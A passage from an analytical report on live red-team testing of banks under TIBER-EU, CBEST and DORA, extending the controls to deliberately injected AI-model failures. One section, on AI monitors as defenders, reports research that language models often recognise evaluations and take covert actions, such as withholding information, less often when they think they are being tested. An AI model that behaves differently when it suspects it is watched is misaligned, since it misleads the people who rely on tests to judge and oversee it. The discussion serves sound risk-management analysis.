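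The regulation sets the highest threshold on paper because it requires exceptional circumstances. A concern is enough under TIBER-EU's risk management rules and under CBEST. The difference is probably small in practice, since a control team lead who fears payments are about to fail can easily call the circumstances exceptional.

TIBER-EU is harder to interpret because one passage allows a halt at any time and another requires the control team lead to consult the test manager first. A bank should not have to wait for the test manager while a server is failing, so a sensible reading is that the control team can stop an attack immediately in an emergency but should consult the manager about a longer pause or a change to the test.

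None of these provisions lets the test manager order an emergency halt. The manager can invalidate a test, but mainly to protect its quality. When a system is in danger, the decision to halt belongs to the people who know what the system does and know whom an outage would hurt.

The control team also has to be able to reach the testers, so the ECB requires contact details for every member of the red team. After the testers stop, any program they have left inside the bank may keep running until somebody deactivates it.

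### Restoring the systems

At the end of a test, the testers delete the passwords they stole, tell the bank which accounts they compromised, and remove their backdoors and other tools. They shut down the channels they used to control those tools from outside. The European Commission's regulation also requires "scope and date kill switches", which presumably disable a tool if it reaches a system outside the test or if an agreed date passes. The regulation lists these switches among the restoration procedures, but the testers would have to build them into a tool before using it.

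A backup that the bank makes during the attack may contain a tester's tool, and restoring it months later would bring the tool back. The Commission therefore requires procedures for future restorations. For example, a bank might label the affected backups and scan them before use.

The ECB would ideally like restoration to wait until after the replay and the purple-teaming exercise, so that testers and defenders can examine the attack as it happened. But in the weeks before then, a real intruder might find and use an entrance that the testers left open. The ECB asks the testers to plan the restoration with both the control team and the blue team, which at least lets the defenders watch these entrances once they know about them.

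### A model that is switched off

Flags are of little use for testing how a bank copes with an AI failure. The bank already knows that its engineers can switch off its fraud model, so proving it would teach the bank nothing. The engineers have to actually switch the model off to find out what the staff and the fallback do next.

The other controls transfer fairly well to this case. Suppose that for half an hour a bank turns off the model that screens card payments, and simple rules take over. Before the test, the control team checks that the rules work, saves a copy of the model and its settings, and measures how long a restart takes. During the test, it watches the payments and can switch the model back on. The engineers don't need a hidden entrance or a stolen password, so they have little to clean up afterwards.

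The control team would still have to consider harmful responses by staff. An operator who does not know about the test might conclude that the whole card system had failed and block every payment. Someone on the control team would have to be able to prevent this, just as someone stands ready to stop a defender from disconnecting a payment server.

The test can harm customers before the service is restored. Suppose customers make 6,000 genuine payments in that half hour, and the rules wrongly decline 3% of them where the model would have declined 1%. The test would cause 120 additional refusals. Most of these customers could pay another way or try again later, but some might miss a train. The rules could also let through a fraudulent payment that the model would have stopped. The bank can estimate this harm from past payments before deciding whether to go ahead, and can reduce it by shortening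 the test.

### A model that gives wrong decisions

Restoring the system achieves much less when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers. The bank in the earlier example receives 200 loan applications in an afternoon and normally approves 60% of them. If an injected error raises approvals to 70%, the bank grants about 20 loans it would otherwise have refused. Stopping the test halfway through would reduce that to about ten, but those customers would still have their loans.

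The regulation's restoration duties cover passwords, testers' tools, backups and data collected during the test, but not what a bank should do about a customer who has signed a loan agreement or a shop that has already shipped the goods. Attack testers have little need for such a rule because they are supposed to stop before a customer is affected, whereas an injected wrong decision has an effect as soon as somebody acts on it.

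How much the bank can undo depends on the decision and on how quickly people act. It can withdraw an approval more easily before it sends the offer, and it can release a transfer the model wrongly held. If the model wrongly releases an instant transfer to a fraudster, the money may be gone within seconds. A wrongly refused borrower might accept a more expensive loan elsewhere that afternoon, and the bank may never hear about it.

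The power to halt would also work differently. In an attack test, the control team intervenes when it becomes concerned about damage. In this test, it knows from the start that the model is giving wrong answers and that customers could suffer. If it applied the same rule literally, it would have to halt the test in the first minute, before staff could notice the failure. The control team would need to set a limit in advance, such as five wrongly approved loans or a maximum total value, and have an automatic switch to enforce it.

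Insurance may also be less useful. A policy that covers misconduct and negligence works for a tester who damages a server by mistake. But an engineer who injects exactly the error in the approved plan may not have been negligent, even if a customer is harmed. The bank would have to agree on cover with its insurer, or set money aside, before the test.

Logging, however, becomes more valuable. The bank could run the correct model alongside the faulty one and record both outputs for every application. It would then know which customers the error affected and could contact them the same day. It could also keep the affected decisions out of the data used to train later models. Otherwise the error might return months after the test, much as restoring an old backup can bring back a tester's tool.

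The safest arrangement would hold each decision before it reaches the customer. Loan officers would see the faulty model's answer and respond as usual, while a check hidden from them would hold back any offer that the correct model would have refused. This is close to a flag, because the bank learns that it would have made a wrong loan, without actually making it. It works only where a short delay is normal. A bank can hold a loan offer for an hour without arousing suspicion, but a customer at a till expects an answer within seconds.

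## Secrecy during the test and confidentiality of its results

A bank hides an attack test from its defenders until the attack ends, so that they behave as they would on an ordinary day. It keeps the findings confidential for much longer, because a criminal could use them to break in.

### Who knows about a test

The European Commission justifies secrecy in Recital 9 of the delegated regulation on the grounds that forewarned staff are more alert. Suppose an analyst normally assumes that a login at three in the morning is a colleague working late. If she knew that testers were active that month, she would probably investigate. The bank would then learn how well she works after a warning, which a real attacker would not give. The Commission gives no figures for this effect, but the effect is hard to doubt.

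Under Article 4, only the control team, the bank's management body, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority may know about the test. Where possible, they refer to it only by its code name. Anyone else at the bank may learn of it only for a strong reason and with the test managers' prior agreement.

Such a secret is hard to keep for months. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) estimates that the control team lead spends 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase, and colleagues may well ask what is taking so much time. The ECB therefore advises control team members to sign a non-disclosure agreement, partly for their own protection. Lawyers and purchasing staff who help with the contracts learn only the outline of the test and may have to sign one too.

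In the UK, the threat intelligence provider should avoid direct contact with the firm's systems as far as possible, so that its research does not set off an alarm. The Bank of England waits until after the attack to score the firm's threat intelligence and defences, because questions about them could make staff suspicious.

A firm that wants a flattering result has a motive to warn its defenders about the test. CBEST providers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has done so or has pressured them to report a better outcome. Reporting their own client is awkward, but providers are also bound by an enforceable code of conduct. The control group must report any suspected leak to the regulator immediately.

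### Containing a false alarm

Defenders who discover the testers will probably treat them as real criminals and alert their managers. The ECB regards this escalation as a key part of the test, because it shows whether the right people hear about an attack in time. The control team should therefore step in only if the response would harm the business or wrongly involve outsiders.

Control team members at the top of the reporting chain can do this, but their timing matters. Suppose the head of security decides to call the police. A control team member who hears of the decision can stop the call, and the bank still learns that the head of security would have made it. The bank would not learn this if the control team intervened before the decision.

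Besides the police, the ECB mentions computer emergency response teams and the platforms on which firms warn one another about attacks. A false warning there could send other banks looking for an intruder who does not exist. A report to the bank's supervisor also counts as an uncontrolled escalation. In such cases, the control team lead pauses the test and resolves the problem while revealing as little as possible, so that the test can continue.

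### When the defenders notice

Defenders can detect an attack without realising that it is a test. If an analyst blocks a stolen account because she believes a criminal is using it, the defences have worked, and the testers can look for another route. Secrecy is at risk only when she begins to suspect that the attacker is a hired tester.

The control team then consults the testers and proposes a way to continue in secret, which the test managers must validate. Recital 9 allows the bank to tell a defender who has detected the test that it is a test, so that she does not discuss her suspicion with the rest of the team. The test can then continue on the other defenders, though no longer on her.

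If no such arrangement can save the test, the testers and the blue team may work together openly as a last resort. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) covers this separately from the joint exercise after the attack. The European Commission describes three methods:

- In "catch-and-release", the testers resume the attack after the defenders have caught them.
- In "war gaming", the participants play through more complex scenarios to test strategic decisions.
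- In a "collaborative proof-of-concept", both sides check a particular security measure or technique together.

These methods can still show whether a control blocks an attack or whether managers make sensible decisions. But they reveal little about whether anyone would have noticed the attack unprompted, since the defenders now know about it.

### Who receives the findings

Once the attack is over and the blue team knows about the test, the findings pass between the bank, its testers and the authorities.

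| Document | Written by | Goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' report | Testers | Control team, which passes it to the blue team and test managers |
| Defenders' report | Blue team | Control team, which passes it to the testers and test managers |
| Summary of findings | Bank | Testing authority |
| Remediation plan | Bank | Testing authority and, if different, the bank's supervisor |
| Attestation | Testing authority | Bank |

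The red team and blue team test reports are the most dangerous of these documents, because a criminal with both would know how to break into the bank and which attack steps its defenders had missed. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the testers describe all their attack actions in technical detail. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) advises defenders to search their logs for steps that the systems recorded but nobody noticed.

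For this reason, the ECB wants banks to control who can read the reports, how long they keep them and how they destroy them. Test managers can ask for versions of both reports and the summary without sensitive information, such as machine names and internet addresses. Presumably only the authority's copy omits these details, since the defenders need the addresses to find the matching log entries. An authority may prefer not to hold such details, because a single break-in could then expose every large bank it oversees.

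Under CBEST, a firm normally removes from its report any personal information, system names and configuration details that the regulator does not need. But the Bank of England wants firms not to redact unnecessarily. For example, a regulator has to know that an old administrator account let the testers into the payment system, but it rarely needs the account's name. Firms could abuse this discretion, although the regulator can request copies of the providers' drafts.

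### The cost to everyone else

Customers and investors cannot check how well a bank did in the test. Even the attestation does not have to show whether the testers reached their flags. They must trust that the authority read the findings critically and that the bank made the repairs.

Other firms learn slowly from a bank's test. In the earlier example, the testers begin their attack on 24 May 2026. If they find a serious weakness in early June, the authority may hear of it at that week's meeting, but the bank's summary is not due until January 2027. The authority then has to combine the finding with others before it can publish a lesson that does not identify the bank. This is especially difficult in a country with only a few large banks, where even a vague description may reveal which one was tested.

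The authorities aim to share lessons from many tests at once. The ECB wants the testing team in each country to analyse the results of all tests there and pass on common threats and weaknesses. The team may also send anonymised findings to a knowledge centre at the ECB, which can combine them across countries. The Bank of England's thematic reports serve the same purpose in the UK. Urgent findings can reach UK regulators sooner, because they expect immediate notice of problems relevant to their work. The regulators could then, in principle, warn other firms.

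The ECB also describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". This is a good argument against publishing each bank's result, because readers might mistake the outcome of three attack scenarios for a judgement on the whole bank.

The argument for keeping results confidential is weaker for totals. An authority could report how many tests firms completed, how many flags testers reached without help and how often a test disrupted a service. These figures would not help an attacker find a weakness, and they would let outsiders judge whether the tests are as useful and safe as the authorities believe.

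### Staff who review AI output

Employees who check an AI system's output are in the same position as the blue team. For example, if loan officers who review a lending model's answers knew it would give wrong answers on Tuesday afternoon, they would read every application more carefully that afternoon. The bank would find out whether they can spot an error when they expect one, but not whether they still look for errors after months of correct answers.

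The control team would have to keep the test secret from the engineers who monitor the model, as well as from the loan officers. These engineers are defenders too, and they might notice an unexplained change in the records of new software. The team would need either a harmless explanation for the change or a method that leaves the usual records untouched and keeps separate ones.

A bank could instead announce that it will run such tests during the year without giving dates. This is fairer to staff, and any extra care they take would last all year. It would also reduce the resentment employees may feel when they learn that their employer deliberately misled them. But officers might dismiss a real fault as a drill, so the bank would have to insist that they report every suspicion in the usual way.

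Containing the alarm would be harder to justify than in an attack test, where the control team prevents a false report of a crime when it stops a call to the police. If a bank officer wants to report that the model has refused qualified customers, and those refusals have already been sent, the report is true. The control team could explain the cause to the authority, but it should not suppress the report. A call-centre employee who doesn't know about the test might also assure a customer who complains that the refusal was correct, and the bank would then have misled that customer twice. Someone on the control team would have to monitor complaints and correct such answers quickly.

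### Customers who have not agreed

Legally, an attack test depends mostly on the bank's consent. The ECB notes that testers act under a contract and with the bank's full consent, which resolves many legal concerns. Individual employees do not agree to receive deceptive emails, although the attack plan sets ethical limits on such tricks. The threat intelligence provider may also collect publicly available information about the bank's customers, but the testers are supposed to stop before they interrupt anyone's payments.

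The bank can accept a risk to its own servers, but it cannot consent on a customer's behalf to a wrong answer that leads to an undeserved loan refusal. A clause in the bank's terms and conditions would do little to change this, because few people read the terms and nobody could realistically refuse only that clause.

Customers, however, can know about a test without spoiling it, because the bank wants to observe the ordinary behaviour of its loan officers. The bank could ask for volunteers, promise to correct any wrong decision within a day, and apply the faulty model only to the volunteers' applications. The loan officers would not know who had volunteered.

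There may be too few volunteers. If 5% of applicants volunteered, an afternoon with 200 applications would include only ten from volunteers. Ten may be enough to test whether an officer catches an obviously wrong answer, but not whether anyone notices a gradual shift in approvals. The bank would need about 20 such afternoons to collect 200 applications from volunteers.

The control team could also submit applications from invented customers, much as it places a dummy record among real ones in an attack test. No real customer would lose a loan, though the invented applicants would need convincing documents and credit histories. If the bank cannot use volunteers or invented customers, it can hold back the faulty decisions before they reach anyone, as described earlier.

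The European Commission mentions possible notices of data breaches after an attack test, but it sets no general duty to tell customers about the test. A bank that injects an AI failure should have to tell customers afterwards, whether or not they consented beforehand. A customer who received a wrong decision needs to know about it to challenge it or claim compensation, even if the bank keeps the technical findings confidential.

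### Suppliers who may notice

Whether a model's supplier notices the test depends on where the bank causes the fault. If the bank changes an answer after receiving it, the supplier sees nothing unusual. If the bank stops sending requests, the supplier sees a drop in traffic and may call to ask why. If the supplier itself has to return the wrong answers, some of its staff must know about the test in advance.

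TIBER-EU already has a procedure for suppliers. The ECB advises the control team lead to approach a trusted contact at the supplier early and discuss the test confidentially with the supplier's senior management. A few of the supplier's staff can then join the control team under the same secrecy rules. The rest are not told about the test, so the bank can also observe whether the supplier's support staff recognise the fault and warn the bank. The contract with the supplier would have to permit such a test.

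### AI monitors as defenders

Some defenders may be AI systems. A bank might use a language model to read the lending model's decisions and alert an employee when something looks wrong. If this monitor recognised the fault as a test, it might behave differently, as a forewarned analyst would. A simpler monitor that only counts approvals cannot recognise a test.

Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from tests or from ordinary use. Given one example of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Stronger models released since then may do better.

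A model that recognises a test can also behave differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that models took covert actions, such as withholding information that a user needs, less often when they believed they were being evaluated. A monitor might similarly be more diligent in a test than usual, which would lead the bank to overestimate its defences. It might also decide that a drill does not deserve an alert, and the bank would then underestimate them.

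Neither group studied a monitor in a bank. Needham and colleagues asked their models directly whether they were looking at a test, which nobody would ask a working monitor. An injected failure in a live service also involves real cases, which should make it harder to recognise than an artificial exam. This favours live testing, but an error that begins exactly on the hour and affects every tenth application might still look artificial.

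The monitor might also find the test plan in emails, calendars or software change records, if it has access to them. The need-to-know list would therefore have to cover software as well as people, and the bank would have to keep records of past tests out of future monitors' training data.

To check whether the monitor recognizes injected faults, the bank could show it a recording of a real past fault and an injected fault of the same size. If the monitor regularly treated them differently, the bank would have reason to distrust the test, although some other difference between the faults might be the cause. The bank could also read the monitor's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but finding none would prove little. Invented applicants make recognition more likely because details that convince a busy loan officer may look false to a model that has read thousands of real applications.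 A bank that uses invented applicants to protect its customers may therefore learn less about its AI monitor.

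## What live tests have found and what harm they have caused

Testers keep finding serious weaknesses in large financial firms, and defenders often miss the attack or see it but cannot stop it. These findings do not show that tested firms lose less to real criminals. Much less is public about the damage the tests themselves have caused.

### CBEST findings from 2023 to 2025

The UK regulators publish a yearly summary of the weaknesses that CBEST testers exploited. The Bank of England bases its 2025 summary on 13 assessments, but it doesn't give the number of assessments for 2023 or 2024. The table shows examples from each year. A weakness missing from one column may still have occurred that year, because the Bank describes only the most common or most significant ones. Multi-factor authentication, in the first row, means asking for a second proof of identity besides a password.

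| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and passwords | Poorly protected administrator accounts; critical servers without multi-factor authentication | Passwords stored in plain text; shared administrator accounts | Weak passwords, some in plain text; accounts with too many rights |
| Networks | Corporate networks not divided into separate zones | "Flat" networks; development and live systems not separated | Critical systems not separated; development and live systems not separated |
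| Configuration | Insecure templates and certificates | Unpatched and inconsistently configured systems | Unpatched and inconsistently configured systems |
| Staff | Technical details in job advertisements; passwords in easily accessible internal files | Staff deceived by phishing; passwords on shared drives | Staff deceived by phishing; helpdesks that did not check who was calling |
| Detection and response | Too few logs; too few specialists for complex responses | Data theft not detected; testers not contained after detection | Poorly tuned alarms; data theft not detected |

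Most of these weaknesses are basic, but a few of them together can allow a serious break-in without any advanced technique. For example, a tester might telephone the helpdesk, pretend to be an employee and get a new password. She might then search a shared drive and find a spreadsheet with an administrator's login. If nothing separates the office network from the payment system, she can use that login to reach the payment server.

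In 2024, the Bank of England found that some firms detected malicious activity but lacked the means to contain it. Some also had no suitable channel for coordinating their response, which can let an intruder inside the network watch the defenders' discussions. A firm that measured only how often its staff detected attacks would miss both problems.

Other firms did well. The Bank of England's examples from 2023 include teams that removed an attacker before an important business service suffered, employees who promptly reported simulated phishing emails, and passwords that testers could not crack. The Bank also found that firms with more mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated attackers. The tests can therefore distinguish strong defences from weak ones, although the Bank does not say how many firms were in each group.

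Improvements are harder to identify. The Bank already called weaknesses in corporate networks a recurring issue in 2023, and they appear again in both later summaries. The clearest change is in threat intelligence, the work of finding out who might attack and how. In 2023 and 2024, firms scored poorly at both planning and carrying out this work. By 2025, most firms rated carrying it out as their strongest area, but planning still had the lowest score.

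These are largely the firms' own ratings, and in 2025 the average score beat the target in every area. Different firms may also have taken part each year. The change could therefore reflect better work, a different group of firms or more generous scoring. Testers still exploited poorly tuned alarms that year, so knowing more about likely attackers had evidently not solved the problem of detecting them.

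### What the figure of 469 counts

Rowe, in *Bank of England on cyber defences*, quotes Carl Hunt, a director at the consultancy Beyond Blue, as saying that the 13 tests identified 469 successful tactics. The Bank of England confirms the two numbers in separate passages but attributes both to the 2025 tests, so it seems fair for Hunt to combine them, which gives an average of about 36 per test.

The average of 36 per firm counts the testers' successful actions, which can include steps short of a break-in. The Bank sorted the testers' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave. A tactic in the catalogue is an aim, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The Bank's summary describes only seven tactics, so the total must include repeated successes or individual techniques. One of the seven is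 reconnaissance, which includes collecting employees' names and email addresses from public sources, something a tester can do without touching the firm's systems.

The Bank also doesn't say how many attempts failed. 469 successes in 500 attempts would suggest very poor defences, while the same number in 5,000 would suggest much better ones. The Bank first published this kind of analysis for 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare. A lower total next year would mean little unless the Bank also published the number of tests, the number of attempts and its counting rule.

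### TIBER tests in the EU

The ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023) counts over 100 tests across the EU by April of that year. Testing in the Netherlands began before TIBER-EU existed, with a pilot in 2017. Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019), in *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*, report that every institution on the Dutch list of critical financial infrastructure had since been tested. The Dutch authorities then planned a second round for 2019 to 2021 and extended the programme to large insurers and pension institutions.

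These figures only count tests. For the results, the public has to rely mostly on what the people running the programmes say. In the Dutch Association of Insurers' *We always work with code names*, an interview from before DORA applied, Rob Wassink, a test manager at the Dutch central bank, said that an audit often finds a firm's basic security in order, and that testers later take its "crown jewels" anyway.

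*Varying shades of red* (Kleijmeer, Prenio and Yong, 2019) reports similar evidence from eight financial authorities, six of which had a testing programme. One authority said the tests found problems that its assessments of firms' cyber maturity had missed. Another observed that its tests always involved some human compromise. An auditor cannot learn from a password policy whether employees would give their passwords to a convincing caller.

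This evidence supports the claim that checks on paper miss important weaknesses, which is part of the argument for testing live systems. But neither Wassink nor the authority compared a live test with the same attack on a good copy of the system. Some of the weaknesses in the CBEST summaries, such as an unpatched server, would probably show up on a copy too, but a forgotten spreadsheet of passwords or a careless helpdesk would not.

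Wassink also described a test at a large financial institution in which the scenario was a ransomware attack, where criminals encrypt a firm's data and demand money to release it. The testers broke in and placed the ransomware. The test's organisers then asked the firm's directors whether they would pay, which could fund criminals, or refuse and perhaps be unable to serve customers for some time. The directors learned from this discussion that they should have considered the question before an attack, and the live break-in had made the question hard to dismiss.

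### Whether tests reduce losses

The published findings cannot show whether testing lowers losses, because they include no comparison group to indicate what would have happened to the same firms without it. Comparing tested banks with other banks would not be enough, because authorities select large and important firms, which attract more attackers than small ones and can spend more on security. Tested banks might have fewer breaches because of their budgets, or more because criminals prefer large banks.

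Even a good comparison would need many firms. Suppose 2% of untested banks suffer a serious breach each year and testing halves that rate. Over two years, the expected totals would be two breaches among 50 untested banks and one among 50 tested banks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

EU authorities do not test every bank in the same year, so they could learn more about whether testing improves security by choosing the order at random and comparing banks already tested with those still waiting. They would also need to measure an outcome more common than a serious breach, such as how long a bank takes to remove an intruder from a practice network.

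Repeated tests of one bank are also hard to compare. The Bank of England encourages firms to hire a different company for each CBEST, so that they benefit from a wider range of methods and do not all depend on one provider. But if the second team reaches fewer flags than the first, the bank may have improved or the team may have been weaker. The authorities that Kleijmeer and colleagues surveyed accepted that no set of rules would make test quality completely consistent.

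For the same reason, the recurring CBEST weaknesses do not prove that testing fails. If most firms in each cycle are being tested for the first time in years, the same problems may turn up even though earlier firms fixed theirs. If firms repair only the particular server or password that a tester used, the problems will return at those same firms. The Bank of England warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. If it published how often testers exploit a weakness that a previous test had found, outsiders could better judge which explanation is right.

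Participants seem to value the tests. Hielkema and Kleijmeer point to the time and money that Dutch firms put into a voluntary programme. The firms paid a third of the cost of running it, on top of the cost of their own tests. Danmarks Nationalbank (2021), Denmark's central bank, based a decision about its programme on "good experiences with the tests". This support is meaningful because firms and central banks see results that outsiders do not. However, they also have a stake in the programmes, and a firm may agree to a voluntary test partly to stay on good terms with its central bank.

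### Continuous testing

Hunt complains that many of the weaknesses found in CBEST tests have lasted for years. In Rowe's article, Hunt calls the tests "limited point in time assessments" and proposes more automated testing of a firm's controls, together with constant monitoring of its risks and repairs.

His point about time is strong. An attack phase of twelve weeks every three years covers about 8% of the period. If an engineer opens a gap in the firewall a week after the testers leave, the next test might not find it for almost three years, whereas an automated check could find it overnight. Automated tools are also well suited to finding the most common weaknesses, since they can search thousands of machines for missing updates or passwords in plain text.

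Automated testing is less good at finding the weaknesses in CBEST's findings that concern people. A program can check whether an alarm goes off, but not whether a tired analyst believes it, whom the analyst tells, or whether the team can remove an intruder who is reading its messages. Defenders also learn to recognise the traffic of a tool that runs every night, so their response to it is weak evidence of how they would respond to an unfamiliar intruder.

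Hunt himself would keep the live tests to supplement a firm's own testing. According to the Dutch Association of Insurers, the Dutch central bank similarly recommends that a firm start with automated scans and ordinary penetration tests, move on to crisis exercises and open collaboration between attackers and defenders, and undergo a TIBER test last.

### The safety record

The authorities' accounts contain little information about how often live tests have caused outages, lost data or set off false alarms. The Bank of England's three summaries do not report whether any test disrupted a service. Hielkema and Kleijmeer review the first Dutch tests without discussing accidents. Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* explains that those involved manage the risks so that a test does not affect critical systems, but this describes an aim rather than past results.

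Banks have hinted that tests do not always go smoothly. AFME, a trade association for large banks and investment firms, responded to the consultation on the DORA rules in *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards specifying elements related to threat led penetration tests* (2024). It wrote that its members had identified, from experience, occasions when the risk of continuing a test would outweigh anything they could learn from it. It also called the disclosure of data from live systems a sensitive area that still needed extra attention.

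AFME named no incident, so these occasions may have been accidents, near misses or cautious decisions to stop. It cited them to argue for more flexibility in managing risk, which gave it a reason to stress the dangers. But its members undergo the tests and know what went wrong.

The association also proposed extending the ban on deliberately interrupting critical functions to every function of a bank, but limiting it to unauthorised interruptions. The European Commission adopted neither change. The second might have allowed a bank to authorise an interruption of its own service.

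Confidentiality could largely explain the lack of public reports of harm. A bank whose payments failed during a test could truthfully tell customers that it had a technical problem, without mentioning the test. The authority might also prefer not to publicise damage from a test it had approved. The lack of reports could equally mean that serious accidents are rare.

It is more informative about major outages than about less visible harm. Customers and journalists would notice if a large bank could not make payments for a day, and somebody would probably ask why. A ten-minute slowdown, a lost file or an unnecessary night's work for the security team could easily stay secret.

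Even if none of the first 100 TIBER tests had caused a serious outage, the risk could still be as high as about 3% per test, assuming every test carried the same risk and using the usual 95% confidence level. For 13 tests without an outage, the limit is about 21%. A 3% chance of stopping payments at a major bank may be too high to accept, so authorities would need a long record before they could call the tests safe from outage counts alone.

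There is some indirect evidence that the controls keep the risk acceptable. Central banks that oversee the tests know far more about accidents than the public does, and they have kept their programmes going. The EU went further and made the tests compulsory, which it would have been unlikely to do if testers regularly brought down payment systems. This evidence depends on trusting the judgement of authorities that had already committed themselves to testing.

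The past may also be a poor guide to the next few years. AFME expects DORA to make experienced testers scarcer and more expensive. Most of the authorities that Kleijmeer and colleagues surveyed earlier also worried about scarce expertise, although a few expected the market to grow once rules created demand. Until it does, more tests may go to people with less experience of live systems, who are more likely to crash a server by mistake.

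## How an injected AI failure differs from a simulated attack

Testers in a simulated attack stop once they have shown that they could cause a failure, but engineers who inject an AI failure do cause it. Netflix and many airports already disturb live operations on purpose, and a bank could use some of their methods for limiting the harm.

### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

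Suppose a bank's fraud model reads the amount of each transfer from a data feed. An engineer changes the feed and by mistake makes it send pounds where the model expects pence. This fault stays dormant until somebody makes a transfer. The model then reads a £9,000 transfer as £90 and gives it a low risk score. The wrong amount and the low score are both errors. The bank's service fails if it releases the money to a fraudster, but not if a second check blocks the transfer.

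The same event can be a failure at one level and a fault at the next. The wrong score is a failure of the model, but an external fault for the payment system that relies on it. Engineers can therefore test the payment system and its staff by replacing the score after it leaves the model, without damaging the feed. This is easy to reverse and lets them choose the exact size of the error. But it skips any monitoring of the feed and the model, which might have caught a real fault earlier. To test that monitoring, the bank would have to inject the fault into the feed, which makes the model's response harder to predict.

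Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish failures of content from failures of timing, and failures with a warning from failures without one. In these terms, a wrong score in the usual format is a content failure without a warning.

### Failures that Netflix causes on purpose

Netflix has injected failures into its live service for years. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool called Chaos Monkey, which picks virtual servers at random and shuts them down during working hours. Netflix engineers responded by designing services that survive the loss of a server. In a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, Netflix treats an entire Amazon cloud region as offline and redirects users to other regions.

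The engineers start each experiment by choosing a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos that customers start each second. They hypothesize that this measure will hold steady despite the fault, and then try to disprove that hypothesis.

Basiri and colleagues argue for experimenting on the live service even when a complete copy is available, because a copy always differs in some way. For example, simulated users do not behave quite like real ones. Their argument supports the view that copies hide some failures, although they were thinking more about software than about the people who operate it. Such experiments are not entirely new to finance, since they cite one that Parrish and Halsey ran on a live trading system as an example of weighing realism against the risk of harm.

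*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a more controlled method. Suppose Netflix wants to know whether customers can still watch videos without the service that records where they stopped watching. Its platform picks 1% of users at random and makes every call to that service fail for them. Another 1% serve as a comparison group. In an example with 180 servers, each group gets two new servers. The platform counts successful and failed video starts in both groups every second, and it stops the experiment early if it detects too much harm to customers.

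Netflix also limits the experiments in other ways:

- They run only on weekdays from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., when engineers are at work.
- All experiments running at the same time may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.
- None may run while Netflix is moving users out of a troubled region.
- The automatic scheduler does not fail a service that lacks a fallback, or one whose failure is known to stop customers from watching or signing up.

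The last limit matters most for a bank. Netflix mainly tests fallbacks it has some reason to trust, and its scheduler skips the services whose failure would do the most harm. A bank that followed this rule would not switch off a model until it had a fallback and had checked that fallback elsewhere.

The automatically generated experiments revealed several misconfigured timeouts and some services that were more critical to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment, the platform added a delay of about 900 milliseconds. The program waiting for responses ran out of capacity, stopped calling the service and temporarily used its fallback for every request. The solution was to shorten the program's timeout. A payment system could have the same problem if its fraud model slowed down.

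The method also missed some faults. One experiment showed that Netflix could cope when a particular service returned errors. Netflix then had an incident in which that service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them. The platform could not imitate that fault. The method could also miss faults that affected only a small group of users. If every owner of a rare brand of television lost service, the total number of video starts would barely change. Similarly, a bank that watched only its overall approval rate could miss a fault that affects only self-employed applicants.

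Even the automatic stop was hard to set, because a single faulty device can produce a stream of errors. The engineers had to raise the error threshold substantially to avoid false stops. A bank would face the same trade-off, since a higher threshold makes false stops less likely but lets the failure harm more customers before the test ends.

Engineers still disagree about experimenting on live systems. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the practice, concludes that live experiments are generally preferable if engineers can control the fault, but some of the writers it covers prefer a separate environment. The stakes also differ between industries. A Netflix customer who loses her place in a film can find it again in a minute, but a failed rent payment may cause a bank customer much more trouble.

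### The two tests compared on five points

The table compares an attack test under DORA with an AI failure test that borrows from Netflix's method.

| Point | Simulated attack | Injected AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the scenario | Methods of attackers who might target the bank | A hypothesis about a fault, such as "staff will notice within an hour if the model approves too many loans" |
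| Harm | Testers demonstrate that they could cause it | Engineers cause a limited amount, or let staff see a wrong answer and withdraw it before it takes effect |
| What is measured | How far the testers got and what the defenders detected | How soon somebody noticed, whether the fallback worked and how results differed from normal |
| Length of exposure | At least twelve weeks | Minutes or hours for each failure, perhaps repeated often |
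| End of the test | The parties agree that the attack is over, or the control team halts it | The planned time runs out, or the test reaches a preset limit on harm |

The difference in harm explains most of the other differences. Testers can spend twelve weeks inside a bank's systems because customers usually notice nothing. An injected failure has to be short because it may affect customers from the first minute.

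A bank can also measure an injected failure more precisely than a simulated attack, by applying the faulty model to some applications and the correct model to others, then comparing the results. A red team has no such comparison group, because if it attacks half of a bank's staff, the other half may hear about it. Testing a hypothesis with a time limit also gives a clear outcome, which looks more like a pass or fail than the result of an attack test does. Authorities that want to keep the test a learning experience would have to avoid using it as a grade.

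Limiting a failure to 1% of cases protects customers but may prevent the test from showing how staff and the fallback would cope with a full failure. In the earlier example, a bank switches off its card fraud model for half an hour and causes about 120 additional refusals among 6,000 genuine payments. If it switched off the model for only 1% of those payments, it would expect about one additional refusal, but hardly any of its staff would notice and the fallback would not have to handle the full load. Netflix can learn a lot from 1% of users because its fallbacks are programs that respond to each request separately. People respond to long queues, complaints and strange totals, so a test of staff may need a larger failure than a test of software.

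If nobody notices a simulated attack, the testers carry on towards the next flag, but if nobody notices an injected AI failure, the engineers restore the model at the agreed time and record that the staff missed the fault. That may be the most important result of the test.

### Faults injected into AI agents

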